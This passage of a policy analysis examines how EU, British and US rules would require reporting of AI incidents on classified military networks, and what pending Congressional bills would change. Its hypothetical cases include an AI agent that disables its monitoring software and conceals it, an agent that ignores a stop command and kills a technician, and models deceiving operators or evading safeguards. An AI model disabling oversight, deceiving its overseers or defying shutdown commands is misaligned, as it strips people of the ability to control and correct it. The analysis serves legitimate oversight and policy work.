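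| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the developer must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. Unlike California's law, the European rules also require the developer to look for incidents. Signatories review media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell customers how to report problems. A signatory could therefore be expected to notice press coverage like that of the Minab school strike, but it might not be able to tell from the coverage whether its model was involved.

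The reports must disclose far more than California's. The initial report must describe the chain of events, the harm and the victims. The final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that produced them. For a military incident, much of this would be classified. Signatories report only "to the best of their knowledge" and record what is missing, so a developer in Anthropic's position, with no access to the logs, could honestly file a report that lacked most of the required information.

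The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral as signatories to the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules. Nvidia, Reflection and Oracle, which also have Pentagon agreements for classified networks, are not on the list. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 if it sells a model with systemic risk in Europe, but it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

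### When military and civilian versions share a flaw

In the earlier example, an AI agent ignored a command to stop at a secret American military facility, killing a technician. Suppose its developer also sells the underlying model throughout Europe and finds the same flaw in the civilian version. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether the developer must file a report with the AI Office.

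The developer's best argument against reporting rests on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. The system at the facility is exclusively military, so the Act does not apply to it, and its failure arguably cannot be a serious incident. Recital 24 supports this, since it excludes an army's use of a product sold for civilian purposes. The developer could add that it never placed the military copy on the European market. A practical objection is that a duty to explain the root cause of military accidents would have the Commission examining military operations.

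The argument for reporting starts from the wording of the exclusion, which covers "AI systems". In the same article, the exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release cover "AI systems or AI models". This suggests that the legislators would have named models here if they had meant to exclude them, and Article 55 regulates the provider of a model. The Code also supports reporting, because its definition of a model can include several versions and its definition of use includes use by "other actors". Unlike Article 73, Article 55 is not limited to incidents in a member state. If its purpose is to warn Europe about dangerous models, the location of an incident matters little.

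The developer's reading is probably right about the accident itself. The argument about models does not overcome the definition of a serious incident, which depends on a system. But the exclusion does not cover the civilian model, whose systemic risks the developer must still assess and reduce. If the flaw could cause a large-scale loss of control, the developer would have to act on it, regardless of how it learned about the flaw.

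The Code gives developers a way to tell the AI Office about such a flaw without filing an incident report. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. Serious incidents and near misses involving the model "or a similar model" are only examples of such grounds, so the duty to update does not depend on whether the military accident counts as a serious incident. The main weakness is that the process can be slow, because the developer has a "reasonable" time to complete the update and then five business days to provide it.

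If the accident happened on a European military network instead, the argument that the developer doesn't have to file an incident report would be stronger. A French developer supplying the French army, for example, could also cite the Act's provision that it does not affect member states' powers over national security. The developer would still have to deal with the flaw in the version it sold to civilians.

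### May the developer tell the AI Office?

A developer may want to report an incident even if it doesn't have to. But it needs the US government's written authorisation to share American classified information with a foreign body, and nothing in the AI Act replaces that authorisation.

The Code has different redaction rules for its two kinds of report. Signatories may redact a Model Report where "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require it, which plainly includes American law. They may redact an incident report only as far as necessary to comply with "other Union law". The Code therefore gives an American company no clear permission to cut classified details from an incident report. The drafters may have assumed that military incidents would never reach the reporting stage.

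National law would usually govern secrecy on a European network, and it isn't "Union law" either. However, the EU's founding treaties let a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A developer could argue that this treaty provision is Union law and justifies the redaction, although the right to withhold belongs to the state rather than the developer.

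Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the information they receive, including trade secrets, national security interests and information classified under EU or national law. According to Osborne Clarke's text, these authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. These protections help once information has lawfully arrived, but they don't entitle a company to send it. The Act has one arrangement for secret documents, which applies when police, immigration or asylum authorities provide their own high-risk systems. The technical documentation stays on their premises, and only cleared inspectors may see it. Developers of general-purpose models have no similar arrangement.

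The Commission can also demand information from a developer and fine it for refusing. If that information were in an American classified log, the developer would have to choose between a European fine and an American prosecution. The Commission must consider proportionality when it sets fines, so it would have good reason not to force that choice. It would be better for the US government to warn the EU about a shared flaw directly, which it could do because the two have had an agreement on protecting the classified information they exchange since 2007.

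Without the US government's help, the developer's safest course is to reproduce the flaw in unclassified tests of the civilian version and include the results in an updated Model Report.

### The Council of Europe and Britain

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own AI treaty, which the EU, Britain and the United States signed in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law, including human-rights obligations. The treaty binds countries rather than companies and sets no deadline for reporting incidents, so it adds little even for civilian systems.

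Britain is outside the EU and appears to have no law that requires frontier developers to report safety incidents to a regulator. Its AI Security Institute works with developers largely by agreement. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for a government contractor to disclose defence information without lawful authority if the disclosure is damaging. The Ministry of Defence could authorise a developer to brief the institute, which is part of the government, but it has no publicly known general duty to do so. A British developer that sells its model in the EU is subject to Article 55 like any other provider.

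### The four events under EU rules

In Event A, an agent disables its monitor and hides this, but causes none of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, so the event would not qualify even in a civilian office. The Code is still more useful here than California's law, which covers only deception of the developer, because the Code's definition of deception includes evading anyone's oversight. The developer would therefore have to consider whether the behaviour undermined its Model Report, but only if it learned about the behaviour.

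The 60 deaths in Event B would easily meet the definition if the system were civilian, even though officers approved the strike. But a targeting system is exclusively military, so the developer probably does not have to report the deaths. If a court accepted the argument that the exclusion does not cover models, the developer would have to report within ten days of becoming aware that its model was involved.

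Whether Event C must be reported depends on who is spying and why. An American official who illegally monitors Americans breaks American law, but the EU definition requires a breach of obligations under EU law. The national-security exclusion would normally cover a European intelligence service. It would not cover a European police force that misused the same model in a criminal investigation, and the developer might have to report a breach of fundamental rights within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

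Event D is the most likely to require a report. The Code explicitly lists the theft of model weights, sets a five-day deadline for reporting it, and does not require that anyone was hurt. The developer could object that theft is not among the four harms in the Act, whose definitions prevail over the Code's, or that the stolen version was never for sale in Europe. The second objection would be weak if the weights were identical to those of the commercial model. Even if both objections failed, the developer might need American permission to tell the AI Office that the theft had happened, and the Pentagon's standard disclosure clause requires ten business days' notice, which is longer than the Code's deadline.

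## Who inside the US government must be told today?

Federal offices with cleared staff can receive details that a developer could not lawfully send to California or EU authorities. Several federal rules already require reports to such offices. These rules are designed to catch spies, hackers and officials who break the law, so they are a poor fit for cases where a model misbehaves and no intruder, leak or unlawful spying is involved.

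### What cleared companies must report

Companies that hold clearances have the broadest reporting duties. The contractor security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (section 117.8, *Reporting requirements*) require a company to write promptly to the nearest FBI field office about possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversion at any of its locations. The company must also report any loss or suspected compromise of classified information to the agency that supervises its clearance, which for defence contractors is normally the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).

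After a suspected leak, the company must immediately begin a preliminary inquiry. If the inquiry confirms the leak, the company must promptly send an initial report. The regulation leaves any exact deadline to the supervising agency. A final report follows the investigation and must include the full name and social security number of whoever was mainly responsible, along with any disciplinary action. This process was evidently written for careless or disloyal employees. The provisions on insider threats also concern people, although an AI agent that abuses its permissions can do much the same damage.

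The provision on cyber incidents is the most likely to cover an AI failure. A cleared defence contractor must "immediately" tell DCSA about any cyber incident on a classified system that DCSA has approved. The regulations define a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that have an actual or potential adverse effect on an information system or the information in it. The definition does not require a human attacker or an outsider, so read literally, it covers an AI agent that shuts down monitoring software on a contractor's Secret network.

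A contractor whose own AI agent misbehaved might still not think to file a report. The report must include a description of the technique, a sample of any malicious software the company has isolated, and a summary of the defence information at risk, so the contractor could reasonably conclude that DCSA is asking about hackers.

The provision also applies only to systems that a contractor owns or operates, or that someone operates for it, so it would miss a failure on a network the military runs itself. The provision lets investigators examine the contractor's equipment only to determine whether someone took defence information out of its systems. If nothing had left the network, they would have no right under it to investigate why the agent acted as it did.

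### The 72-hour rule for cyber incidents

Defence contractors are probably more familiar with the deadline in clause 252.204-7012 of the Pentagon's purchasing rules, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), which requires them to report a cyber incident to the Department through an online portal within 72 hours of discovering it. Subcontractors that handle the same kind of information have the same duty.

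The clause protects sensitive information on unclassified contractor systems. The Pentagon added the word "unclassified" to the definition in a 2016 rule to make this limit clear (Federal Register, 2016). But a contractor must also report an incident that affects its ability to provide "operationally critical support", such as airlift or essential logistics, and this requirement is not expressly limited to unclassified systems. It might therefore cover an attack on a classified AI system that schedules military flights.

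A separate clause for cloud companies, 252.239-7010, requires them to report all cyber incidents related to the service they provide under the contract. It has no such limit, so it could cover a classified cloud, but it doesn't set a deadline in hours.

Two parts of the 72-hour clause would be useful after an AI failure. The contractor must keep the relevant monitoring data and images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The Department may also share what it learns with organisations that could help diagnose the problem, which could include the model's developer. If a similar rule applied to military networks, investigators of a strike like the one at Minab would be more likely to find the logs.

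As part of the Pentagon's rewrite of its purchasing rules, its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* revises the information security part, but the changes it describes mainly concern Chinese military companies and other prohibited sources. An "other transaction" agreement like OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal would contain the 72-hour reporting duty only if the parties wrote it in.

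### The new contract clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has written a clause specifically for large language models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier.

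GSA's March draft required contractors to report incidents to the contracting officer and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber agency, within 72 hours and then send daily updates (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026, *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*). The June draft required notice within 72 hours of discovering an incident (the law firm Venable, 2026).

According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause requires the contractor to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a "material violation" of the clause. Will describes another duty, which gives the contractor seven days to disclose a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes its answers more biased or less truthful, or degrades its performance. The contractor would probably have to disclose an update that made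 an agent more likely to switch off monitoring software, but the seven-day rule might not apply if the agent had been just as likely to do so from the start, because nothing would have changed.

GSA also changed which suppliers the clause covers. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft had separate terms for the "LLM Developer", the company that trains the underlying model. The final version drops that category and defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

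That makes sense for privacy but less for safety. A developer in Anthropic's position never sees a prompt, so it may handle no government data and owe no notice under the clause. Yet it is the company most likely to discover, through its own research, that the model has a dangerous flaw.

The clause probably has little effect on classified deployments. It is mainly for GSA's own contracts, including the government-wide ones that other agencies order from, whereas the Pentagon negotiated its classified AI agreements itself. If an agency did buy a model for a classified network under a contract with this clause, the contracting officer might lack the clearance or need-to-know required to read a full account of an incident.

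| Contractor rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Does it reach classified systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 117.8, espionage and sabotage | Possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversion at a company location | FBI, with a copy to the supervising agency | Promptly | Yes |
| Section 117.8, leaks | Loss or compromise of classified information | Supervising agency | Promptly after a preliminary inquiry | Yes |
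| Section 117.8, cyber incidents | Cyber incident on an approved classified system | DCSA | Immediately | Yes, but only contractors' systems |
| Clause 252.204-7012 | Cyber incident on a covered contractor system | Defense Department | 72 hours from discovery | Generally no |
| GSA clause, violations | Material violation of the clause | Contracting officer | 72 hours | Unclear, probably rarely |
| GSA clause, changes to the model | Material change that weakens safeguards or performance | The government | 7 days | Unclear, probably rarely |

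All these duties run from companies to the government. None of them requires the government to tell a developer that its model failed.

### Questionable intelligence activities

Defence personnel have their own reporting duties, which are strictest for intelligence work. Department of Defense Directive 5148.13, issued in 2017, requires them to report any "questionable intelligence activity", meaning one they have reason to believe may break the law, an executive order, a presidential directive or the Department policy that governs it. They normally tell their chain of command, but can go to a lawyer or an inspector general instead. The Department's senior intelligence oversight official then receives serious cases immediately and the rest in quarterly reports. Above that official is the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small panel that advises the president.

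Staff must report even unintentional violations. If a software fault led a model to search Americans' communications without an approval that the Department's procedures require, staff would still have to report the search. However, the report would mainly concern the broken rule and might contain little about why the model broke it.

The directive also covers "significant or highly sensitive matters", which need not be unlawful. These are events that could damage the reputation of the intelligence agencies or raise doubts about the propriety of their work, for example by prompting press coverage or a congressional inquiry. An official could reasonably put a deceptive AI agent in this category. But the test depends partly on how bad an event would look, and a technical failure that harmed nobody may not look very bad to someone unfamiliar with AI safety.

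The directive does not help much with AI used outside intelligence work. A model running on a Secret network to plan spare-parts deliveries could fail repeatedly without the directive requiring anyone to report it.

### Inspectors general and Congress

Inspectors general oversee agencies from within and have investigators who can handle classified evidence. Employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies may bring them an "urgent concern". The term includes a serious or flagrant deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, so they don't have to show that anyone broke the law. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency head has 7 days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

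A cleared OpenAI engineer supporting an intelligence agency could use this procedure to report that an agent had lied about disabling its monitor. It may be the best lawful way for a company's staff to report a classified AI failure to someone independent of the team that runs the system. But it is optional and useful only if the engineer can see the failure. Some potential complainants may also doubt how independent inspectors general are, since President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

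Inspectors general must also report particularly serious or flagrant problems to the agency head immediately, and the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days.

Under the National Security Act, intelligence agencies must keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant intelligence failures. The president must ensure that the committees hear promptly about any illegal intelligence activity. Members of Congress don't need clearances, so classification alone doesn't prevent agencies from telling them, although agencies may withhold some details to protect sensitive sources and methods.

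The act does not define a significant failure. If a model reported a threat that did not exist and the agency acted on it, a committee could fairly call that an intelligence failure, while the agency might call it a software defect it had already fixed. The armed services committees are entitled to notice of certain sensitive military and cyber operations, but no general statute requires the Pentagon to tell them when an AI model malfunctions.

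### What remains of the federal guidance on AI?

The government's main guidance on its own use of AI excludes classified deployments. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI and to stop using it if it does not meet minimum standards. The memorandum does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. Under federal law, those systems include ones used for intelligence, weapons or the command of military forces, as well as any system that handles classified information under the procedures for protecting it. This definition covers practically every deployment on a classified network.

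President Biden issued separate rules for these systems in a national security memorandum of October 2024. A companion framework banned some uses of AI and required agencies to assess and monitor others. It also required them to create procedures for reporting and investigating misuse. That requirement was the closest the government had come to a general reporting rule for AI in national security.

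It is unclear how much of this is still binding. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and told officials to review the policies adopted under it, but his order did not revoke the memorandum itself. Agencies may have kept some of the internal procedures, but Pentagon policy has since moved towards fewer restrictions, most clearly in Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of January 2026.

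Even if fully in force, the framework would have left much of the problem unsolved. Its reporting procedures covered misuse and operated within each agency. It set no deadline for telling a developer or another agency with the same model about a malfunction.

### Does anyone collect the reports?

No federal programme existed to "comprehensively monitor" AI incidents or reports of AI vulnerabilities as of 2 June 2026, according to Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*. The firm was commenting on a proposal in Congress to create one at the Pentagon.

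DCSA, the FBI and the intelligence oversight official can each receive reports of some AI incidents, but they have different purposes, and no rule appears to require them to pool their AI cases. If the same model disabled monitors at three commands, one command might report it to DCSA as a cyber incident, another might report it to an oversight official, and the third might handle it locally. Nobody would necessarily notice that all three incidents involved the same model.

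Since June, GSA's clause has created new notices, but they go to individual contracting officers. The White House has also arranged secret safety measures with AI companies. These could include a way to report incidents, but the public can't assess them. Lawmakers were already criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" when Tucker reported on the measures in August.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was also considering new recommendations on AI incidents under the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Wiley. These could help agencies describe incidents consistently, but would not by themselves require anyone to report them. Congress has separately told the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. That team could plausibly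 study failures, but assessing a model before use is different from collecting incident reports afterwards.

None of these measures is a comprehensive programme, so Wiley's statement still seems correct in December 2026, at least based on public information.

### Could one of the federal AI centres do it?

Two federal centres are obvious candidates to receive classified incident reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST tests commercial models and is the government's main point of contact for their developers. The NSA's AI Security Center works to protect AI systems from theft and attack, particularly systems that national security agencies use.

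CAISI has the more relevant expertise for Event A, because it studies how models behave. It works with developers largely through voluntary agreements, and when the Commerce Department announced its current role in 2025, the department assigned it to lead *unclassified* evaluations. Under Obama's order, the Pentagon could still send a Secret report to suitably cleared CAISI staff, as could a developer with the Pentagon's permission. But CAISI has no evident power to demand such a report, and no rule requires an agency to send one.

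The NSA's legal position is much stronger. Its director is the "National Manager" for the security of national security systems, and President Biden's National Security Memorandum 8, issued in 2022, requires agencies to report known or suspected compromises of those systems to the National Manager. The agency therefore already has the authority and the secure channels to receive classified reports of security incidents. Its authority to receive mandatory reports comes from this wider role rather than from its AI centre. Congress gave the centre a statutory basis in the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, but the centre's listed work is mostly research and security guidance.

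That authority concerns compromises and unauthorised access, and an incident in which an agent misuses properly granted permissions may involve neither. The NSA may also have a conflict of interest, because it reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos model and would sometimes receive reports about its own deployments.

The two centres could divide the work, with the NSA receiving the classified report and CAISI's cleared staff helping analyse the model's behaviour. Existing law seems to allow this as long as the agency that controls the information agrees. For failures that are not security breaches, the arrangement would be voluntary unless the president or Congress made it compulsory.

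### Which of the four events must someone report?

Event D, the theft of a model's weights, has the clearest reporting rules. If the thief took them from a contractor's classified server, the contractor would have to tell DCSA immediately, and also the FBI if it suspected espionage. If the server belonged to an agency, the agency would have to tell the NSA. A developer that ran the server itself would know at once. Otherwise, none of these rules guarantees that the developer would learn its property had been stolen, though the FBI might well tell it, since the FBI often warns companies about hacking.

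The rules are also strong for Event C, the official who uses a model for illegal surveillance. If the official works in defence intelligence, colleagues who learn of the surveillance must report it as a questionable intelligence activity, and the president must ensure that the intelligence committees hear about it. Federal law also requires agency heads to refer evidence of crimes by government employees to the attorney general. An integrator's staff who noticed the surveillance would have no duty under section 117.8 to report the official, because that section's rule on "adverse information" covers only the company's own cleared employees. They could still go to an inspector general.

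Event B, the mistaken strike that kills 60 people, would lead to reports about the deaths, but not necessarily about the model. Commanders would have to report a possible violation of the law of war, although an honest mistake is not usually a war crime. If the nomination came from an intelligence agency's system, the agency might also have to tell the intelligence committees about a significant intelligence failure. The contractor rules would apply only if there had also been a security breach. A military investigation might examine the software, but none of the duties described here requires anyone to determine whether the model caused the error, or to tell the model's developer.

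Whether anyone must report Event A depends largely on who runs the network. If a contractor runs it, the contractor probably must report immediately to DCSA under the literal definition of a cyber incident. If the regional command runs it, the agent's action could count as a cybersecurity violation under the military's procedures, and the command's technical staff would then report it to the military's cyber defenders. Because the agent was sorting intercepted messages, its action could also be a questionable intelligence activity if the disabled monitor enforced rules on Americans' privacy. If the monitor only checked the agent's performance, the command could plausibly treat the episode as a fault, restart the software and make no report.

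## What would the bills before Congress change?

Three proposals before Congress would make it harder for a military command to keep an incident like Event A to itself. A draft of the House's annual defence bill would create a Pentagon-wide programme to collect reports of AI incidents, and two Senate bills would require AI companies to report incidents to the Pentagon. Congress had passed none of them by 7 December 2026.

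### A Pentagon incident programme

The House proposal, section 1501 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, would require the defence secretary to name one official to receive reports of AI incidents from across the Department, look for recurring failures and issue alerts. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains the text, which the committee's cyber subcommittee drafted in May 2026. Legislators often attach smaller proposals to the NDAA because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades.

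The draft defines a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system does at least one of four things:

- it causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- it operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails;
- it materially degrades mission performance or reliability, either in real use or in realistic conditions;
- it behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

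This definition is much wider than California's. It includes incidents in which nobody dies, near misses, and a model's deception of either its developer or a government operator. The programme would also collect reports of vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could cause trouble but have not yet. The draft makes no exception for classified networks. It would apply to the NSA but not to the CIA, which is outside the Department.

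The draft is vaguer about who must report and when. It requires "prompt reporting" but sets no specific deadline, and the law firm Wiley pointed out in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that the draft does not make clear who would have to report. The secretary would presumably settle both points in regulations.

The official would decide whether each report needed a response from the whole Department, from one programme or from a local unit. If a report needed a Department-wide response, the Department would have to write a plan to correct the problem, and someone would have to confirm that any fixes in the plan were in place before operational use continued. If Event A needed such a response, the command could not simply restart the agent. A command that depended on the agent would therefore have a reason to argue that the problem was local.

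The most useful provision for classified deployments may be the requirement that the programme include a way to provide "timely access to and sharing of relevant logs, system data, and model information". That could let a developer's cleared researchers read the record of what an agent did, which Anthropic was never able to do. But the draft does not say who gets access to what, so the Department could comply by collecting test results from developers without sharing anything with them.

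Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors "at any tier" could also report incidents through a protected channel. The Department would have to set up procedures to protect classified information submitted this way. The draft has no such requirement for mandatory reports, though the ordinary classification rules would still apply to them. A cleared engineer could send the Secret log from Event A to the official over an approved network, because both would be working within the system that controls the log. If the log belonged to a restricted compartment, the official would also need to be on its access list. A central office without that access would miss incidents in some of the most sensitive deployments.

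Congress would receive a report each year from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrective action taken. The report would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

Section 1512 of the same draft would make the programme more necessary. Under it, the Department would aim to put new commercial models on its shared AI platforms, including classified ones, within 30 days of their public release. That would leave little time to find faults before soldiers start using a model.

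### Gillibrand's contractor bill

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would put the reporting duty on companies. Section 5 would require the Pentagon to add a reporting clause to its AI contracts, including existing ones, within 90 days of enactment. The clause applies to any "agreement", so it would cover the flexible deals that fall outside standard purchasing rules.

The duty covers seven kinds of incident:

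| Covered incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by the model itself | 72 hours |
| Attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain or influence sensitive AI information or systems | 72 hours |
| A supply-chain compromise that could affect a model the Department uses | 72 hours |
| Poisoning, manipulation or unauthorised alteration of training data, safety filters, monitoring systems or similar components | 72 hours |
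| Discovery of a material vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls | 7 days |
| "Materially concerning model behavior" that the Department did not already know about from an earlier disclosure | 7 days |
| Any other incident for which the secretary decides that timely notice is necessary | None stated |

"Materially concerning model behavior" includes deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action. It also includes large increases in certain capabilities, such as hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research. A developer that trained a model to be much better at hacking would therefore have to tell the Pentagon, even if the model behaved as intended.

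The clause covers any model that the contractor develops, trains, hosts or provides, not only the copy that the Pentagon uses. If OpenAI discovered that its commercial agents sometimes disable monitors, it would have to report this, and the Pentagon could then check the agents on its classified networks. OpenAI would also have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. This broad coverage is probably the bill's biggest contribution to safety on classified networks, because developers can study their commercial models freely and have many more users to learn from.

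The exception for behaviour that the company has already disclosed could undo much of this. A developer might write in a model's documentation that it "may occasionally deceive users" and later argue that this disclosure covered a serious deception. The bill requires the secretary to issue guidance with examples of reportable incidents, and the secretary could use it to clarify that a vague warning does not count as disclosure.

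The bill also leaves unclear whether the duty would reach a developer that supplies its model through an integrator. When the military used Claude through Palantir's platform, Palantir arguably "provided" the model under its own contract, so the bill would have required Palantir to report. The bill does not require an integrator to pass the clause on to its subcontractors. The secretary would also decide which models to designate as frontier models, and a company with no designated models would have no duty under section 5.

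A contractor would send its report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The secretary would then pass it to the contracting officer, the NSA's AI Security Center, Cyber Command, and the offices responsible for AI, information technology and purchasing. The secretary could also choose to include other agencies, so CAISI's model testers might receive reports too.

The secretary would have to notify the House and Senate armed services committees within seven days of receiving a contractor's first report, or of the Department discovering a covered incident itself. On networks where the developer has no logs, the second trigger means Congress could hear about an incident that the developer knew nothing about. It would also make Congress less dependent on the Department's willingness to share information, after a year in which the two disagreed publicly, as Field (2026) describes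 in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. But the bill does not require the Department to tell the developer, which may be the only company able to retrain the model.

Section 5 would not require disclosure "inconsistent with the protection of classified information". This exception would rarely prevent a report altogether, since the Department usually controls the information and can provide a secure channel. But a 72-hour deadline would not justify emailing a Secret log to an uncleared contracting officer. Nor would it allow a developer's cleared engineers to brief the uncleared colleagues who normally write its incident reports, so the engineers might have to write the report themselves.

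### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Gillibrand introduced with Banks in October, focuses more on espionage and theft. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. The 2025 prototype contracts were worth up to $200 million each, so they might qualify if the bill counts a contract's maximum value, but might not if it counts what the Pentagon actually spends. A developer with a $90 million contract could run the same kind of model on the same network and have no duties under the bill.

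The secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. Companies would have to describe their security practices, disclose who has access to model weights and training, and report past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime, so executives would have a reason to check the information first. A company that cannot see what happens on a classified network could still truthfully certify that it knew of no problem there.

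The bill has the same two deadlines as Gillibrand's own, but the longer one, seven days, starts at a different point. According to Vincent, it would start when a company discovers that a vulnerability or worrying behaviour is *material*. Under Gillibrand's bill, it would start when the company discovers behaviour that the Pentagon's guidance lists or that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material.

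The difference could move the deadline by weeks. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company did not grasp their significance until July. OpenAI could argue under the Banks–Gillibrand bill that the seven days began in July, while the Pentagon could argue under Gillibrand's bill that a reasonable person would have been worried in May.

| | House draft, section 1501 | Gillibrand bill, section 5 | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
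|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Not specified | Companies that develop or provide a designated frontier model | Companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions |
| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours or 7 days | 72 hours or 7 days, plus a certification every 90 days |
| First recipient | An official whom the secretary names | Under secretary for research and engineering | Defense Department |
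| What Congress receives | An annual report | Notice of each incident within 7 days | Unclear |
| Protection from retaliation | Limited | None in section 5 | Unclear |

### Will any of this be in the final defence bill?

What the bills would change was not public as of 7 December 2026. The House passed H.R. 8800 by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but committee and floor amendments may have changed the subcommittee's wording before the vote. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before the House vote because of the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*).

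The NDAA then became part of the negotiations to avert a government shutdown. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step on 3 December towards combining it with a stopgap spending bill. Political Wire's *Thune Eyes 'Megadeal' as Shutdown Looms* (2026), which quotes Politico, reports that senators were ready to release the text as soon as 7 December. House Republican leaders preferred to pass the spending bill alone and perhaps take up the NDAA the following week.

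It is unclear whether either Senate bill has moved past introduction. The sponsors' best chance this year would be to get the bills' language into the same package. If a bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A similarly named provision in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would have the Pentagon write voluntary guidance on insider threats for AI contractors, but it would create no duty to report incidents. If the final NDAA has a section on "insider threats" at AI companies, that section may therefore do nothing about incident reporting.

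### What do contractors object to?

Wiley, which advises government contractors, called the House draft's definitions "incredibly broad" in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, noting that they cover "harms" the draft never defines. The wording supports this complaint. A near miss counts only if it could have caused *significant* harm, but the draft sets no minimum for harm that occurs. If a chatbot gave an officer the wrong room number and the officer missed a meeting, that could count as unintended operational harm when the definition is read literally.

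If people file too many trivial reports, important ones could be missed. Congress could fix this by requiring the harm to be significant in both cases. Narrowing the definition to deaths or cyberattacks would be a mistake because it would exclude Event A. The official can leave minor cases to local units, which reduces the work of responding to them but not the work of reporting them.

The firm's second complaint is that the draft offers weak protection. It bars the Department from punishing a good-faith reporter "on the basis of that report alone", but the Department could still cancel a contract because of the fault the report revealed, or because of the report and one other reason. After what happened to Anthropic, a company might not trust that distinction.

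A good reply to part of this complaint is that the Pentagon must be free to stop using a targeting model if the company reports that it is dangerously unreliable. Full immunity would protect bad products. A better rule might bar the Pentagon from treating a promptly filed report as evidence of poor performance when it awards later contracts, but let it restrict the model as much as safety requires.

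Because the protection restrains only the Department, it also would not stop an integrator from firing an engineer who reported a fault in its product. A separate federal statute protects defence contractors' employees who report lawbreaking or a substantial danger to public safety, but an odd failure in a logistics model may be neither.

Wiley also expected that developers might be slower to share unfinished models with the government if any weakness became reportable. Such delays would matter because early access lets the government find problems before a model is widely used. The House draft reduces this risk by covering only incidents that arise within the Defense Department, so it should not apply to CAISI's tests at the Commerce Department or to a company's own experiments. The objection is stronger against Gillibrand's bill, which seems to cover models that a contractor has never offered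 to the Pentagon. A developer could not avoid that bill's reporting duty by withholding an unfinished model, but it could by not becoming a contractor.

### Should companies report on themselves?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects instead to relying on companies to report on themselves. In a 2025 paper with Sarah Myers West, she argued that AI companies had taken over decisions about acceptable risk that should be made democratically.

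Under both Senate bills, the company would be the first to judge whether an odd result was "material", and it could lose money by deciding that it was. Even an honest company may judge its own model too kindly, as Anthropic did in its first account of the summer break-ins, which it later had to correct.

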